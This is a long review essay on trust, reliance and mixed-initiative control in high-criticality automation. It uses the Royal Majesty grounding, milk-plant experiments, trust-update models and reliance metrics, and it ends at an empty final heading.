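# Trust, etiquette and mixed-initiative control in high-criticality automated systems

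## High-criticality automation and the problem of trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. High-criticality systems, such as those in airliners, chemical plants and hospital wards, are systems in which a fault can kill people, lose large sums of money, or both. They seldom run without an operator, meaning anyone who uses, supervises or can override the automation. The operator remains responsible for the result and has to decide how much to rely on equipment that he or she may only partly understand. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have treated that decision largely as a matter of trust.

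The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty comes up throughout the literature on trust in automation. Investigators reconstructed it in unusual detail, and its events can be used to define most of the basic terms.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard, on a voyage of about 677 nautical miles to Boston. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the accident to the GPS antenna cable, which separated at its connector about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do, and estimated the ship's position from the last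 known point, the speed and the heading, without accounting for wind or current. Over the rest of the voyage, an east-north-easterly wind and the sea pushed the ship some 17 miles off its track.

The receiver switched to dead reckoning, although retellings often say the autopilot did. The difference matters because the two machines came from different manufacturers, and the warning failed to pass between them. Raytheon's receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room behind the officers' console, in characters much smaller than the normal status information. It also marked its outgoing data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The autopilot, made by STN Atlas, did not check the invalid marking. Its designers had expected a receiver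 without satellite data to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, while Raytheon's designers had assumed that any connected device would read the marking. The map on the central console therefore kept showing the ship on its track, with no change to the display.

The autopilot should still have warned the officers, because it calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly while both drifted away from the ship's true position. The officers knew from earlier, short GPS disturbances that this alarm usually sounded when the position data went bad, and they had no reason to think it could stay silent through a failure that lasted the whole voyage.

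Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, but he took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that supplied the map, so the check could not reveal a GPS error. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate land-based radio system, which showed the correct position at the grounding site. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. Two of the other officers said they had compared the systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was doing so deliberately.

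On the evening of 10 June the chief officer picked up a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, and he accepted the target as the right one. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at eight, never found the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He later testified that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Lookouts reported high red lights to port, which ships in the lanes do not normally see, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but took no action. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket. The grounding injured no one and cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue.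 The error had gone unnoticed for more than 34 hours by the NTSB's count, though Lee and See give 24.

The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display", a phrase that is better known than the rest of its verdict. The board named four probable causes. Two concerned the officers' conduct, namely their over-reliance on the automation and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. The other two were the company's failure to train the officers in the automation and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. The board added that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly fitted to the people working with it.

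### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both uncertainty and vulnerability matter. An officer who could see the whole coastline would not need to trust the receiver, and one with nothing at stake would not care whether it was right.

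Reliance is the behaviour of depending on automation, whatever the operator feels about it. Trust and reliance usually go together, since people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but one can occur without the other. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Someone may also depend on a machine without much faith in it because they have no alternative.

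The distinction between reliance and trust limits what an accident report can establish. The charts and testimony from the Royal Majesty prove reliance, but trust has to be inferred from them. The NTSB says only that the officers "may have believed" that three and a half years of good service had made a second source of position unnecessary. The inference is easy for the chief officer, who said the displays had made it unnecessary to confirm the buoy. The second officer's false report to the master is harder to interpret. Confidence in the map would explain it, but so would reluctance to admit that he had missed a buoy, since he had joined the company less than six weeks before.

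Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. The officers' trust was reasonable while the receiver had satellite data, because the receiver was then accurate to within 100 metres. They kept trusting it after it lost that data.

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, gave the field its vocabulary for the resulting failures in 1997. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish four things:

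- Use is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of the automation. Trust, workload and risk all influence it, and people differ so much that it is hard to predict.
- Misuse is over-reliance: depending on automation where it is wrong or unsuited to the situation. It leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions.
- Disuse is under-reliance: neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous event is.
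- Abuse is a fault of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for what this does to human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever is left over.

The Royal Majesty is a standard example of misuse. Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Disuse leads to fewer accidents and fewer investigations, which probably makes it look rarer than it is.

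Abuse is the least quoted of the four terms and in some ways the most useful, because it draws attention to decisions people made long before the accident. On the Royal Majesty, someone placed the receiver's screen out of sight of the console, someone left the external alarm unconnected, and the company bought none of the classroom or simulator training the manufacturer offered. Parasuraman and Riley hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and the NTSB's list of causes fits that claim well. The autopilot's maker had even warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in overseeing it.

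### Supervisory control

The ship's officers were exercising supervisory control, in which an operator sets goals for a computer, the computer handles the moment-to-moment control, and the operator watches and steps in when something goes wrong. A helmsman corrects the rudder by hand, while an officer supervising an autopilot enters the waypoints, engages the system and monitors it.

In *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found jobs of this kind in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail, deep-sea manipulators and the monitoring of hospital patients. These jobs require people to take in large amounts of information quickly and draw complex inferences from it, and their decisions can have very serious consequences. An operator can spend hours with little to do and then have only minutes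 to understand a failure.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the premise that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. On the Royal Majesty, automation had changed the officers' job from working out the ship's position to monitoring a position that a machine supplied. People do this kind of monitoring poorly, for reasons that later experiments made clearer.

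### Stages and levels

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a model that divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A machine can take over any of these stages to varying degrees. The cockpit system that prevents mid-air collisions provides an example of each.

| Stage | Cockpit example |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | The system interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and obtains their range and altitude. |
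| Analysing it | It projects the flight paths and estimates the time to closest approach. |
| Choosing an action | It selects a manoeuvre and instructs the crew to climb or descend. |
| Acting | On some airliners the autopilot flies the manoeuvre; on most, the pilot does. |

An older scheme ranks the possible divisions of labour between person and computer on a single scale of ten levels. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the version that later writers usually reprint, the person does everything at level one. The computer offers a full set of options at level two, a short list at three, and a single suggestion at four. At five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at six it does so unless the person vetoes it within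 a set time. From seven upwards it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at seven, only on request at eight, and only if its own program calls for it at nine. At ten it acts without regard to the person.

The scale is easy to remember, and engineers and regulators adopted it widely. Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than he expected. But one number cannot show who does which part of the work. One system might gather and interpret all the data and leave the choice to the pilot, while another might leave the pilot to decide from raw instruments and then carry out the decision. Both could get the same middling rating, yet they would fail in entirely different ways. The Royal Majesty's autopilot would rate perhaps seven or eight for steering, but that rating does not cover the source of its position data, which is what failed. A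 good display or a well-designed override can also increase both automation and human control, whereas a single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of control.

Dividing the work into stages answers the first complaint, but it may not let a designer predict how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran realistic simulator studies of process control over some twenty years, report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance in those studies. They were replying to David Kaber, another researcher who had questioned the evidence for levels of automation, and they agreed with much of his criticism. Their experience is a good reason to use stages and levels to describe a system, and to be wary of safety forecasts based on them.

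### The question of manners

Users of the ten-level scale often overlook that the computer has the same authority to act at levels seven through nine, and that only the information it gives the person changes. Yet an operator at level nine is in a far worse position than one at level seven.

In 2004 Parasuraman and Christopher Miller, who worked on the design of human-machine systems, asked whether the way a machine communicates changes how people trust and use it, even when the machine has no face, voice or personality. Other researchers were studying courtesy in computers that had these features. Parasuraman and Miller were interested in the engine monitors and autopilots used in high-criticality work, where many engineers assumed that manners didn't matter. They tested the idea in a small flight-simulator experiment.

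They used "machine etiquette" to mean the expected and forbidden behaviours by which people read meaning and intent into what a machine does, and they applied the idea to the Royal Majesty. A human navigator who lost the satellite signal would have told the officer of the watch, so everyone on the bridge would have taken a navigator's silence to mean that the signal was good. On this account, the officers interpreted the machine's silence in the same way.

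The etiquette interpretation is attractive, but the accident cannot confirm it, because the NTSB explained the same silence without reference to etiquette, citing a one-second chirp, tiny letters and a screen in the wrong room. The concept of etiquette is useful here only if it predicts something that visibility and loudness do not. It would take an experiment to show, for instance, that two equally noticeable messages have different effects because one of them is rude.

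Etiquette matters most when the machine can act without being asked. In mixed-initiative control, either the person or the machine may start, propose or take over an action, so designers must decide when the machine may interrupt, when it must ask and what it must report. The Royal Majesty's receiver had a little of this initiative, since it changed its method of finding the ship's position without requiring anyone on the bridge to accept the change.

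## How operators form, lose and regain trust

Lee and See place trust in the middle of a sequence taken from social psychology. Operators' beliefs about a machine shape how much they trust it, their trust shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if time, workload and the equipment allow. Most of the theory concerns the early part of this sequence, where people use information about a machine to form trust in it.

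### What operators judge

The information operators use to decide whether to trust automation falls into three categories: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it so far. Process is how the automation works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that.

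The officers of the Royal Majesty had years of evidence about their receiver's performance. They seem to have known less about process; otherwise they might have foreseen that the receiver and the autopilot could go wrong together. They also seem to have misjudged the purpose of the autopilot's alarm, which they took for a warning of bad satellite data.

People also infer one kind of information from another. A long record of good results suggests a sound method, and an operator who understands the method can guess how the machine will perform in new conditions. Lee and See argue that trust based on several kinds of information is fairly stable, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly. They draw on research about couples, in which trust based on a partner's motives lasted better than trust based on the partner's record. The comparison needs care because a machine has no motives.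 Its purpose can only be what its designers intended, and the operator knows that only if somebody has explained it.

### Reasoning, category and feeling

Operators turn this information into trust through analytic, analogical and affective processes, which usually work together. In the analytic process, the operator reasons explicitly from the evidence to estimate how likely the machine is to do what is needed. This takes knowledge and time, and studies show that expert decision-makers seldom do it in full.

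On the analogical route, the operator puts the machine in a category and trusts it as they trust that category. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. Hearsay affects trust in much the same way. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Bliss and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that gossip understating the false alarm rate counteracted the delay.

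In the affective route, trust depends on how operators feel when a machine meets or breaks their expectations. In the 1980s, the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff interviewed a boiler operator who had judged his furnace by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire. He felt uncomfortable once computerised controls took him away from these cues. Breaches of etiquette may also affect trust partly through such feelings.

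Lee and See consider feeling the strongest of these influences. Their best evidence comes from a gambling task. Before healthy people could say which choices were risky, they showed a bodily stress response ahead of those choices and began to avoid them. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but chose badly. This is good evidence that feeling guides decisions under risk, but weaker evidence about control rooms, because the task did not involve supervising a machine.

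### Three ways for trust to miss its target

Calibration is only one test of whether trust is appropriate. Lee and See add resolution and specificity.

Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust reflects differences in automation's ability. Suppose one controller is right 99 times in 100 and another 60 times in 100, and an operator rates their trust in them 7 and 6 out of 10. The ratings are in the correct order, but a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in trust.

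Specificity has two forms. An operator with high functional specificity trusts each part or mode of a system on its own merits, for example relying on an autopilot to hold altitude but not to manage the descent. An operator with high temporal specificity adjusts trust as the machine's ability changes from moment to moment. The Royal Majesty's officers lacked temporal specificity when they kept trusting a receiver that had lost its satellite signal.

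### What operators bring with them

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir later organised the influences on trust by source. Their 2015 review covered 101 papers containing 127 studies, according to Sheridan's *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019). The review divides trust into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances, including workload, risk and the operator's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the system. Some of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar machines, and the rest changes as the operator watches the system work.

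What people hear about automation before using it can considerably affect how they rely on it. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, cites a driving study by Körber and colleagues in which an introduction that encouraged trust led drivers to rely more on the automation and pay less attention. The effect of disposition is harder to interpret. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about their readiness to trust automation surprisingly detected more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%). Lee and See suggest that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, but say this needs testing.

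### The milk plant experiments

Much of what researchers know about how operators lose trust comes from experiments with a simulated dairy. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir, working with Neville Moray, had students run the simulation. A pump sent raw milk to a heater, and the students had to keep the milk hot enough to pasteurise without burning it. They could set the pump rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray then introduced constant or random errors into the pump and into the display of its rate.

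Muir and Moray (1996) report in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. Random errors reduced trust more than constant ones, perhaps because an operator can allow for a pump that always runs high. Distrust spread between functions of the same component but not to other components. Operators watched automation more closely when they trusted it less. They mostly used automation they trusted and worked by hand when they did not trust it.

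Muir expected operators' trust to develop as it does in couples, from predictability to dependability to faith. In the results, the best predictor of overall trust was faith at first, later dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See attribute this reversal to the written description operators received, which told them what the automation was for before they had seen it do anything.

That sequence has not replicated well. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and ran two replications with Japanese students. The first was also published in a journal as *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021).

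| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students | 6 female and 6 male engineering students |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Best predictor of trust, in order | Faith, dependability, predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

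These samples are all too small to show conclusively how trust develops. The first replication lost three operators whose plants crashed, leaving nine for the analysis. At two points, the nine operators' ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped so heavily that they were barely distinguishable statistically. I would put little weight on any fixed order of stages.

The replication did support the broader finding that visible signs of error affect trust out of proportion to their effect on performance. Operators gave the pump an average trust rating of 83 out of 100 when its display was accurate and 75 when the display varied at random. Errors in the pump had no clear overall effect on trust, even though plants with a constant pump error scored lower than those with a random one. Jieun Lee concludes that trust depended on what the system displayed, while output depended on its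 actual behaviour.

### How fast trust comes back

John Lee, who later wrote the review with See, used the same kind of plant to follow trust from trial to trial. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. He and Moray summarised the pattern in an equation, which two US Air Force researchers reproduce and adapt for fighter pilots in Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. With its products multiplied out, it reads:

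$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and P is the plant's performance from 0 to 100. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (an average deviation of 15% from the operator's setting) to 4 (35%). The subscript t marks the current trial, and t−1 marks the previous one.

The first term gives trust inertia by carrying 57% of its previous level over to each new trial. If the largest fault occurs for one trial without reducing output, trust drops immediately by about 3 points. One trial later it is only half a point below its starting level, and after another it is 0.3 points below. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until it settles about 4 points below where it started.

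The equation therefore implies a quicker recovery from a single fault than the literature, which usually describes broken trust as slow to return. According to Jieun Lee's account of the same experiment, trust could partly recover even while the fault continued, but it did not return to its old level. In the equation, only better performance can produce that partial recovery, for instance when operators learn to work around the fault. A lasting gain of 10 points in performance eventually adds about 1.1 points of trust. But the equation has no term for a permanent loss, so it cannot reproduce the failure of trust to return to its old level.

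Studies of automated driving have found that trust can recover fully. Kraus and colleagues (2019), also cited by Jieun Lee, followed drivers whose car occasionally asked them to take over. Trust dipped just after a request but otherwise kept rising as the car drove without error. A car that hands over control tells its driver that it has reached a limit, whereas a pump that silently delivers the wrong amount gives no warning. This difference may explain much of the disagreement about how quickly trust recovers.

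### Trust and self-confidence

Operators who doubt the automation still have to decide whether they would do better by hand. That decision depends on their self-confidence, meaning their belief in their own ability to do the task manually. If two operators both trust a controller at 6 out of 10, the one who rates her own skill at 8 has a reason to switch to manual, while the one who rates his at 4 has a reason to leave the automation on.

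In John Lee's second experiment, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the plant's three automatic controllers. These figures are high for a study of human choice, though including individual bias raises them by letting the model start from each person's habits. The same kind of model worked with different faults in a further experiment. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

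Later results show the same pattern, but less strongly. In Jieun Lee's second replication, operators used the automatic pump 31% of the time when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and 25% of the time when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. The number of manual adjustments differed much more, at 19 and 45 respectively. Jieun Lee warns that differences between individuals may account for some of this, since the 90 cases came from only ten people.

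Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people managing a simulated warehouse used automation more when they trusted it more and trusted themselves less. The same was true of people trying to identify hostile ships. In the ship task, use of automation differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, how difficult people found the work did influence whether they used automation. Patton also reviewed earlier studies and found that trust alone was only weakly linked to reliance.

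The choice also seems to depend on responsibility. Lewandowsky and colleagues, whose study Lee and See describe, let operators of a pasteurising plant hand the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same software ran the pump either way. Trust was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when operators thought the controller was a machine. The researchers suggested that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but keep all of it when they hand a job to automation.

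Operators can judge a machine correctly and still wrongly reject it because they overrate their own skill. They would then need accurate feedback on their own results, since telling them more about the machine would not help much.

### Counting successes and failures

The Beta model is a simpler way to quantify how trust rises and falls. It keeps two running totals, a for evidence in the machine's favour and b for evidence against it, and sets trust equal to a/(a+b). Each success adds to a, and each failure adds a larger amount to b, on the assumption that people give failures more weight than successes. The model is named after the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability and has a mean of a/(a+b).

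Suppose an operator starts with a and b both equal to 2, so that trust, a/(a + b), is 0.50. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. Ten successes raise trust to 12/14, or 0.86. One failure then cuts it to 12/17, or 0.71. The operator has to see 18 more successes for trust to return to 0.86, or 30/35.

The higher trust was before the failure, the more successes it takes to restore it. An operator whose trust was T needs 3T/(1−T) successes, which is 3 for a trust of 0.50 and 57 for 0.95. The extra weight on failures also harms calibration. If the machine succeeds 90% of the time, this operator's trust will eventually settle at 0.75 rather than 0.90.

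The Beta model captures the fast fall and slow return of trust that many studies report, but it represents memory less well. The order of events doesn't affect its totals, so an operator who saw the failure first and the ten successes afterwards would also end at 0.71. In John Lee's equation, by contrast, the influence of old events fades with every trial. The Beta model also makes trust respond very little to failure after long experience. After 1,000 successes, one failure would lower trust only from 0.998 to 0.995, which is hard to reconcile with operators who lost trust at any sign of incompetence. Shrinking both totals slightly before each new event would let old evidence fade and correct much of this.

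Distrust in the milk plant stayed within one component, so a model of the whole plant would need a separate total for each component. Lee and See report that trust changes a lot with a machine's ability in some people and hardly at all in others, so no single weight for failures will suit everyone. The model is most useful for one person and one function with clear successes and failures, and even then someone has to estimate the weights from that person's own ratings.

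### Errors on easy cases, and what to say afterwards

The basic Beta model also treats all failures alike, whereas operators tend to lose the most trust when a system fails on cases that a person finds easy. An operator can recognise such an error at once, while an error on a hard case may pass unnoticed or seem excusable. An error on an easy case also gives the operator more reason to doubt how the system reaches its answers. If a program that reads scans misses a fracture that any trainee would see, the doctor may reasonably wonder whether it is working at all.

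Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose the doctor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the program is defective. A sound program misses 1 in 1,000 easy cases and a defective one misses 1 in 20. On hard cases, the sound program misses 1 in 5 and the defective one 2 in 5. A miss on a hard case should raise the doctor's estimate of the chance of a defect from 10% to about 18%, while a miss on an easy case should raise it to about 85%.

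This reasoning is sound only if the same cases are easy for the program and the doctor. A program that works from different features may get an obvious case wrong and still be excellent at cases people find hard. A doctor who responds to such an error by ignoring the program's advice on hard cases loses help where she needs it.

After a failure, a designer may want the machine to apologise, explain what happened or promise that it will not happen again. Lee and See's theory gives reasons to expect different effects from each. An explanation supplies information about process, and can show the operator which functions the fault affects and which still work. Jieun Lee's review lists the amount of information about a fault among the factors that influence recovery. A promise concerns future performance, so the next few trials will show whether it holds. An apology gives the operator no new information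 about how the machine works, so it would have to act through feeling or through the impression it gives of the people behind the machine.

These are predictions from a theory, and the nearest evidence Lee and See offer comes from organisations. When the original offence had been against people's values, attempts to restore trust through rules and legal procedures failed and could make matters worse. In the gossip experiment, a false rumour restored people's quick response to an alarm whose false-alarm rate had not improved. An apology or a promise from a machine that still has its fault could similarly lead the operator to trust it more than it deserves.

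## When reliance is appropriate and how it is measured

An operator whose trust matches the machine's ability still has to decide, case by case, whether to accept its output or check it. That decision depends on how often the machine is wrong, but also on how serious an error would be, how much effort a check takes, and how likely the check is to catch an error.

### A rule for checking

Let e be the chance that the machine is wrong, C the cost of an error that gets through, c the cost of a check, and d the probability that the check catches an error if there is one. An operator who accepts the output unchecked can expect to lose eC. One who checks pays c every time, and still loses C if an error slips past, which happens with probability e(1−d). Checking is cheaper when c + e(1−d)C is less than eC, which simplifies to:

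$$e \cdot d \cdot C > c$$

For a hypothetical machine with e = 0.02, d = 0.8 and c = 1, the threshold is C = 1/(0.02 × 0.8) = 62.5. If an error costs 1,000, a check costs 1 and saves 16 on average, so the operator should check every time. If an error costs 50, a check saves only 0.8 on average, so the operator should accept the output without checking. The machine is equally reliable in both cases and deserves the same trust.

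On the Royal Majesty, the hourly plot of GPS positions could not detect GPS errors, so its d for them was zero. A comparison with Loran-C could have detected them. Suppose a comparison took $5 of an officer's time and caught 90% of GPS failures, and that an uncaught failure cost $7 million, as the actual grounding did. The comparison would have been worth its cost even if the chance of a failure was one in a million.

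The rule ignores the burden of correcting a caught error. If that burden is R, C becomes C−R. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a version in minutes for someone who searches a draft for an error and whose chance of finding one falls with each further minute. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, checking is worthwhile only when the machine's error rate is above about 0.85%. But the worker has to know the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below that threshold, somebody would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

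In this model, underestimating the machine's error rate also wastes more time than overestimating it. A worker who believes the machine errs a tenth as often as it does can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including time spent on escaped errors. One who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7 minutes. These figures come from the mathematics, and Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers.

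Whether people check a system's output also depends on their incentives. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who bears the effort of checking while the employer bears most of the loss from errors. If the worker loses 50 from a missed error and the company loses 1,000, the worker in my example has no reason to check, though the company has good reason to want the check done. An investigator might blame the missing check on excessive trust, even though the worker's trust was accurate and the incentives caused the omission.

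### Short of time, or less accurate than the machine

When time is short, c rises because it includes whatever the operator neglects in order to check. A hurried check also catches fewer errors. Suppose time pressure raises c from 1 to 10 and cuts d from 0.8 to 0.4. With C at 1,000, the check now saves 8, which is less than c, so it is no longer worthwhile. An operator who lacks time for every worthwhile check should generally start with those that save the most per minute. For example, a check that saves 6 in two minutes should come before one that saves 16 in eight.

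A person who errs more than the machine changes the calculation of whether checking is worthwhile, partly because operators who catch an error may fail to correct it. Huang and Vishnoi's model accounts for this by multiplying the benefit of catching an error by the person's success rate. If the person gets the task right half the time, the stakes must be twice as high for checking to be worthwhile (125 in the example, ignoring the effort of redoing the work).

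The other is that the person may overrule the machine when it was right. Their model leaves this out, but it can matter more. If f is the chance of wrongly overruling a correct output, the rule becomes:

$$\bigl[e\,d - (1-e)f\bigr]\,C > c$$

With e = 0.02 and d = 0.8, the bracket turns negative once f exceeds about 1.6%. Beyond that point, checking does harm, and higher stakes increase the harm. The operator then needs a better check, such as an independent instrument, because using the old one more diligently will not help.

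An average error rate also hides differences between cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a mathematical study of how to verify AI reasoning, derives a rule for operators who have some quick indication of whether an output is right. They accept the output if their confidence in it is above one threshold, reject it if their confidence is below a lower one, and run a full check in between. If accepting a wrong output is 50 times as bad as having to run the check, and rejecting a right one is 5 times as bad, the operator should accept above 98%, reject below 20% and check the rest. The rule only helps operators who can tell doubtful cases from safe ones.

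### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when people accept the machine's advice where it is right and reject it where it is wrong. But many experiments report how often people agreed with the machine, or how often they switched to its answer after first disagreeing. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and pointed out that neither measure shows whether the advice people took was correct. Agreement rates also include people who reached the same answer alone and so did not rely on the machine.

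About half of those studies use a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. For these measures, a person answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong.

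The following invented operators each disagree with the machine 60 times on questions with two possible answers.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the machine is right (40 cases) | 30 | 40 |
| Switches when the machine is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 2 |
| Overall switch rate | 70% | 70% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Right in the end | 38 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

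A and B have the same switch rate, but at the end A is right only slightly more than half the time, while B is nearly always right.

Splitting the results this way can change what an experiment appears to have found. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the overall gain is not evidence that explanations helped people spot bad advice. Likewise, in a 2025 experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three interventions reduced over-reliance in at least some versions but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

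I see two difficulties in applying these measures to high-criticality work. First, of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 tested novices and 20 had people answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer watching an autopilot seldom works out an independent answer first. Second, the measures score each decision by its outcome. An operator who sensibly skips a check when the loss from an error is 50 will accept a wrong output 2% of the time, and each of those cases counts as over-reliance.

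### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, replace the case-by-case verdict with expected results. They look at cases where person and machine disagree, and compare people's scores with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They then split the shortfall into two parts:

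- Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues separate them by calculating the best score anyone could reach while following the machine exactly as often as the real person did.

Suppose there are 100 disagreements, again with two possible answers. In 50 clear cases the machine is right 90% of the time, and in 50 murky ones it is right 30% of the time. Always following the machine gives 60 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows it only in the clear cases and gets 45 + 35 = 80. Now take an operator who follows it 70 times, in 40 clear cases and 30 murky ones, and gets 60. Someone who followed it equally often but chose the cases perfectly would get 72. Of the 20 points the operator lost, 8 are reliance loss and 12 are discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues divide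 both by the 20 points that good judgement could add, which gives 0.4 and 0.6.)

They applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't improve results because they led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would have helped little.

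In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done better in every condition by always following it. Such a task can hardly show whether people and machines do better together. The method also requires known answers and good data on both the people and the machine. Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat the experiment's own data as the true odds, which overstates how well an ideal decision-maker would do and may exaggerate the losses, though a more cautious calculation supported their conclusions.

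### What trust questionnaires can show

All of these measures need a record of behaviour. Asking operators how much they trust the machine is much easier, and researchers have several standard questionnaires for this. One of the most widely cited is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements about trust and distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7 after using a system.

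A score on such a scale cannot show calibration by itself, because nobody knows what score a machine that is right 90% of the time should get. People also give one rating for a whole session, which obscures changes in trust during it. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to put trust, reliance and ability on comparable scales with a sorting game. Players will decide what share of the work to give a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of it. The researchers have published only the design.

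A more serious problem is that the answers may not predict what people do. Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023).

### Seventeen aviators

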